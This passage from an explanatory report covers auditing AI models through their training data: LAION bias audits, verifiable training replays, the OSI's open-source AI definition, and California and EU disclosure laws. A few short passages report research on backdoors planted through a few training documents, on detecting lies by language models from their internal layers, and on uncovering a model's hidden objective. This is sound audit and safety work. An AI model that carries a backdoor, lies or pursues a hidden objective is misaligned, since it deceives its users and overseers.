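R² measures how closely the model's bias follows a straight-line relationship with the imbalance in its data, so this result doesn't mean that the data causes 60–70% of the bias. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, the points would lie on a straight line and R² would be 1, even though the model had made the bias much worse. Someone still has to test the model to find out how biased it is.

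The remaining 30–40% is another reason to do so. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of it comes from indirect associations between words and some from the training process. Using curves instead of straight lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points. For CLIP, the explained share ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on which pictures of men and women they used for the comparison. Their results on ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the comparison assumes that LAION-400M has a similar mix of images.

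A 2024 paper by Birhane and others, also summarized by Girrbach and colleagues, found that larger training datasets can make models more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals. It compared models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on LAION's list of two billion entries. As with the captions, size may not be the whole explanation, since LAION had also loosened its filter. But because both lists were public, researchers could at least connect the change in the models to a known change in the data.

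OlmoTrace, a tool from Ai2, searches the training data of the Olmo language models for passages that match a model's output word for word. A match gives the auditor a document to read, but it doesn't prove that the document caused the output, especially if the same phrase occurs in thousands of other documents.

Experiments on the training data give better evidence of cause. The Open Source Initiative describes a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorized or forgot it. They could do this because Ai2 had released the full dataset and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

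### What published data cannot prove

A developer could publish a clean dataset, train on something else and blame rounding when a rerun gives different weights. To remove that excuse for Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip. They also fixed the order of the documents and the random numbers, and published a fingerprint of the model's state after each training step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer, even a Mac, and compare fingerprints. The fingerprints would differ if the developer had added an undisclosed document to that step.

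This works only for the steps that somebody replays, and the run had 80,957. If the developer had tampered with one and auditors checked 1,000 at random, they would have about a 1.2% chance of finding it. A few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, so the guarantee requires auditors to together replay the whole run. Training took about 28 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips, so repeating it on a single H100 would take more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many volunteers.

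Donaghy and colleagues report that the method also takes about five times as much compute as ordinary optimized training, but that comparison leaves out the fingerprints. With fingerprints at every step, as in the actual run, their figures imply nearly seven times as much. They trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B had in its main training, and it scored lower on average across standard tests (25.4 against 31.9). Nobody has yet shown that the approach is practical for a large commercial model.

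Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, which is promoting this technology, and they describe its core library as proprietary. Their point about rounding holds regardless of who makes it, but claims about how practical the audit is should be tested independently. Even a complete replay would show only that these files produced these weights, not that the files were lawful to use or free of bias.

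### Does an auditor need more access or more queries?

Goyal and colleagues compared seeing inside a model with having computing power and extra queries, and found that the value of seeing inside depends on the task. They did not test access to training data; "data" in their study means queries.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for the first of their three tasks, in which the auditor had to estimate a demographic parity gap, as in the hiring example. With enough computing power, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect many outputs has most of what they need to estimate it.

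The results were different when auditors had to catch a dishonest developer, who sometimes reported the model's answer to an input other than the one the auditor had submitted. Auditors who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. They did better when they could also see the model's raw scores and internal layers.

Access to a single internal layer provided most of the benefit in detecting lies by large language models. With 3,000 conversations but no internal layers, the auditor's AUC was 0.90. One layer raised it to 0.92 with just 100 conversations and to 0.98 with 3,000. Detectors with full access and the most data had an average AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained to recognize. For some kinds of lie, more access made detection worse.

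An open-weight release already gives auditors the internal access that helped in the second and third tasks. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether the training data would have helped further, and leave that to future work. They cite an auditing game in which a team with both the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both, the comparison doesn't show how far it would have got with the weights alone.

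## How much about training data should a developer have to disclose?

An auditor who has only the weights often can't find out what data the developer used, so the developer has to supply that information. The best-known standard for how much to supply is the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published on 28 October 2024. Compliance is voluntary, but the OSI will object if a developer that falls short calls its model open source. California and the European Union have since made some disclosure compulsory, but they require much less detail.

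### What the definition requires

The definition starts from four freedoms that the free software movement has long demanded for programs: to use, study, modify and share them. To exercise these freedoms, people need the form of the program that a programmer would choose to work on, which for ordinary software is the source code. For a machine-learning system, the Open Source Initiative lists three components: the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". The last means enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must include:

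1. a complete description of all the data, including data that the developer cannot share, covering where it came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it;
2. a list of all publicly available training data and where to get it;
3. a list of all training data that third parties can supply, including for a fee, and where to get it.

The developer can therefore comply without handing over any data, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) points out.

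The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter than the organization's definition. It says developers must share "open" data, meaning data that anyone may copy and pass on, while the definition only requires them to say where to find that data.

It is also unclear how much detail is enough. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed. Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, is a harder case. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* said Falcon would fail an earlier draft of the definition even with an acceptable licence, because its developer had not shared data information. The later FAQ says Falcon would probably pass if its legal terms changed. Nobody is responsible for settling such cases, since the OSI reviews legal documents and does not certify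 models.

### Why the OSI did not require the data itself

The main reason the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gives is that developers may lawfully train on some data they may not lawfully publish. Patients might agree to let researchers train a medical model on their records but not to publish them. According to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), EU copyright law has an exception that allows training on copyrighted works but gives no right to redistribute them. Some training methods also never combine the data into one dataset. In federated learning, for example, each hospital trains on its own records and sends only the resulting adjustments to a central model.

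Copyright law also differs between countries. The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models, went offline after a copyright complaint in the United States, though the Open Source Initiative thinks sharing it may be legal in Japan. If the definition of open source AI required the dataset, Pythia might be open source only in Japan. A model and every application built on it could also lose that status if somebody withdrew the data years later.

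The OSI also worried that restricting the label to models trained only on open data would limit it to a niche, which the FAQ calls "tiny", while closed developers went on using everything else. By September 2025 that niche included Ai2's Olmo models, which the OSI praised for being trained entirely on open datasets. A year earlier, the OSI had said that one of those datasets, Dolma, seemed to have the same legal problems as the Pile. Anyone can download Dolma, but that doesn't settle whether Ai2 has the right to distribute everything in it.

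Mozilla and EleutherAI supported the definition. Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, said in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) that it went further than many supposedly open models do. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, said in Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* that it served the needs of independent researchers. Open Future, a European think tank, worked with the OSI on the data governance questions the definition left open. In 2026, Mozilla counted sixteen prominent open releases and found none with the required data recipe, which suggests that most well-known developers will not disclose even as much as this compromise requires.

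### Critics who want more, less or no definition

The Free Software Foundation said in October 2024 that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless its training data also respected the four freedoms the foundation campaigns for. It accepted that a developer might have good moral reasons to withhold medical records, and that people might be justified in using the resulting system, but it would still call that system nonfree. This is a good answer to the OSI's hospital example, because a model can be worth having without meeting the definition of open source.

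Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objected that the public cannot reproduce the work of building a system if the developer keeps the training sets secret. Developers in the deep-learning team of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, use the term "ToxicCandy" for a model with a free licence but no free training data.

Two other critics doubt that AI needs its own definition of open source. Bruce Perens co-founded the OSI and wrote its original definition of open-source software. Amanda Brock runs OpenUK, an industry body, and once sat on the OSI's board. A year after the AI definition's release, both told FOSS Force they still opposed it. Brock said the existing software definition still worked, and that the new one had encouraged companies to invent their own. She would define openness separately for software, data and models.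 Perens said the new definition was supposed to reduce "openwashing", or calling something open source when it isn't, yet the OSI still named openwashing as the problem in its anniversary report.

Meta rejected the definition from the opposite side. It said that no single definition of open source AI exists, according to the slides for the Open Source Initiative's *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025), and it also argued that earlier definitions don't fit today's complex models. Meta had a commercial interest in the outcome because it promoted its Llama models as open source and they failed the OSI's test.

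The critics also dispute how the OSI reached its decision. The OSI says that volunteers analysed what people need in order to use, study, modify and share a system, and that they ranked training code and transparency about data above the datasets themselves. *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the OSI's own forum, alleges that the position on data had not moved "one millimeter" all year despite consistent protest. Part of its evidence is GPT-4o's summary of town-hall transcripts, but the author had told the model to look for signs of bias and predetermined positions, which made it likely to find some. The OSI's account doesn't fully answer the complaint either, because a large minority could have dissented strongly even though datasets ranked low.

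The definition has not changed since, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) still listed version 1.0 on its website on 1 December 2026. *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a session at the All Things Open conference in October 2025, promised recommendations to the OSI's board for an updated version. The OSI held a meeting in North Carolina on 21 October 2026, the first in a series on the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salon* (2026).

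### Would the definition help an auditor?

The data clause serves people who want to build or change a model, but auditors often want something else. The FAQ says that training data is important for studying a model, but that practitioners don't necessarily use it to modify one.

One of the OSI's examples shows the difference. In explaining its draft, the OSI said that a model trained on posts licensed directly from Reddit could qualify if another developer could build an equivalent model from Reddit posts in the Common Crawl archive. The second model might well have the same biases, and experiments on it might explain them. But a Reddit user who wanted to know whether the first developer had trained on her deleted posts could not find out by searching the second developer's data.

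How much an auditor can learn depends on which of the OSI's four classes the data falls into:

| Class of data | What the definition requires | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | Where to get it | Almost everything |
| Public: anyone may view it while it stays online | Where to find it | Its contents, until pages change or disappear |
| Obtainable: a third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | Where to get it | Its contents, if the auditor can pay and the supplier agrees |
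| Unshareable: medical records, for example | A detailed description | Whether the description is plausible |

For public data, a full list could support audits like those of LAION, which worked largely from links and captions. But the definition doesn't say how detailed the list must be, so a developer might write only "Common Crawl, 2014 to 2021", which nobody could search for hateful captions. The code requirement could partly make up for this. If the archive had not changed, an auditor could regenerate the list by running the developer's filtering code over it, at considerable expense. The images would still be on other people's websites, and many of the links might be dead, as with LAION.

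A detailed list also carries a risk, because a developer that published every web address could unknowingly distribute links to illegal images, as LAION did.

The gap is widest for unshareable data, because the only description comes from the company under audit. The FAQ's example is a hospital that reads the description and assembles a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. That would help the hospital, but not a patient who suspects that the developer used her records without consent, or an auditor who suspects that the description is incomplete. The OSI says developers should have "explainable reasons" for withholding such data, but under its definition no one is responsible for judging those reasons.

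### What California requires

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, whether free or paid. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on twelve topics, such as the sources or owners, the number of data points and the dates of collection. On several topics, a yes or no may be enough. For example, the developer must say whether the data includes personal information but doesn't have to say whose it is.

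The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but not open-weight models. It also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, including by fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model may not know what data the original developer trained it on. The law refers to data "used by the developer", which suggests that the fine-tuner only has to describe the new data, but no court has yet ruled on this.

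An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. The law firm ECJ says legislators replaced these descriptions with the summary partly to protect trade secrets, and asks whether developers could now just list their sources without identifying who supplied which dataset.

OpenAI's disclosure shows how little detail a developer may choose to give. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the disclosure dates the start of collection to around 2018 and groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems into broad categories: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader could not use this to find out whether a particular novel is in the data, or why GPT-5 recognizes phrases from Chinese pornographic websites.

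Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that even a partial account of its data sources would help rivals decide what to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, which is a narrower ruling than upholding it. He found that xAI has a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim but has not shown that it is likely to, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought it implausible that no consumer could use information about a model's datasets, but he left open whether further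 evidence might show that high-level summaries have little value for important decisions.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must still comply in the meantime.

The appeal is awkward for California because a summary that reveals less is easier to defend against xAI's trade secret claim, but it is also harder to show that such a summary helps anyone.

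### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

The Commission's template, published in July 2025, is more specific than California's list. Developers must name large public datasets. For data they scraped from the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper could probably find itself on such a list, but an illustrator with a small personal website probably could not. The summary would also not show which pages or pictures the developer took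 from any site.

Open-source models still need a training summary, though they are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The reason given in the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, is that releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its data. The Act counts a model as open source if the developer publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use under a suitable licence. A model can therefore be open source under EU law but fail the OSI's definition.

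Both laws compel disclosure from developers that would never volunteer it, which the OSI cannot do. But neither requires the filtering code or a file-by-file record like the one the LAION auditors had.

### Do lists of contents leave out the reasons?

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that more detailed lists would not fix this. A list shows what is in a dataset but not why the developer chose it, so people have little basis for contesting the choice. His example is web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or in what order they collect them. Research on crawlers suggests that these methods can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. Orr also objects that dataset documentation is usually written afterwards and makes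 a messy series of decisions look like an orderly plan.

The LAION audits partly support him. Birhane's team could criticize LAION's similarity cut-off partly because LAION had explained how it chose the number, which the dataset alone would not have revealed. But Thiel could establish that the list contained links to CSAM without knowing anyone's reasons, and a writer who wants to know whether a developer copied her book needs a list of the books it used.

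The OSI's definition partly meets Orr's demand, since it requires the filtering code and an explanation of how the developer selected the data. California requires only a summary of the purpose of any cleaning. None of the three would show an auditor the options a developer considered and rejected.

### Inspecting data without publishing it

Privacy and copyright are reasons not to publish training data, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse all inspection of it. Some developers have already had to allow confidential inspection in copyright lawsuits.

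In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company in September 2024 on how their side could inspect its training data. Reviewers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and work in a secured room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection and without phones or cameras. They could take notes but not copy any of the data. The public could read these rules but not see the data.

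Inspection went less smoothly in the suit that the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* brought against OpenAI. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that their team had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data on machines OpenAI supplied, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the search results stored on one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but the lawyers said that without the original file names and folders they could not use it to show where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a settings change they had requested. Either way, auditors who work on a developer's machines depend on the developer to preserve their work.

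Litigation can also make facts about training data public. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup used evidence exchanged by the two sides to state in a public ruling in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement gave authors a searchable list of about 480,000 works. California's law gives authors nothing comparable. However, a book's presence on the list means that Anthropic downloaded it and doesn't prove that any particular model learned from it.

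Courts give access to training data only to people who sue, and only for questions relevant to the case. A copyright plaintiff has no reason to count slurs in captions or look for medical records. The inspections that Birhane and colleagues proposed would be broader, because independent auditors would choose their own questions. The auditors would need to store their results where the developer could not erase them. They would also need evidence, such as Open-1B's fingerprints, that the developer had trained the model on the files they were given.
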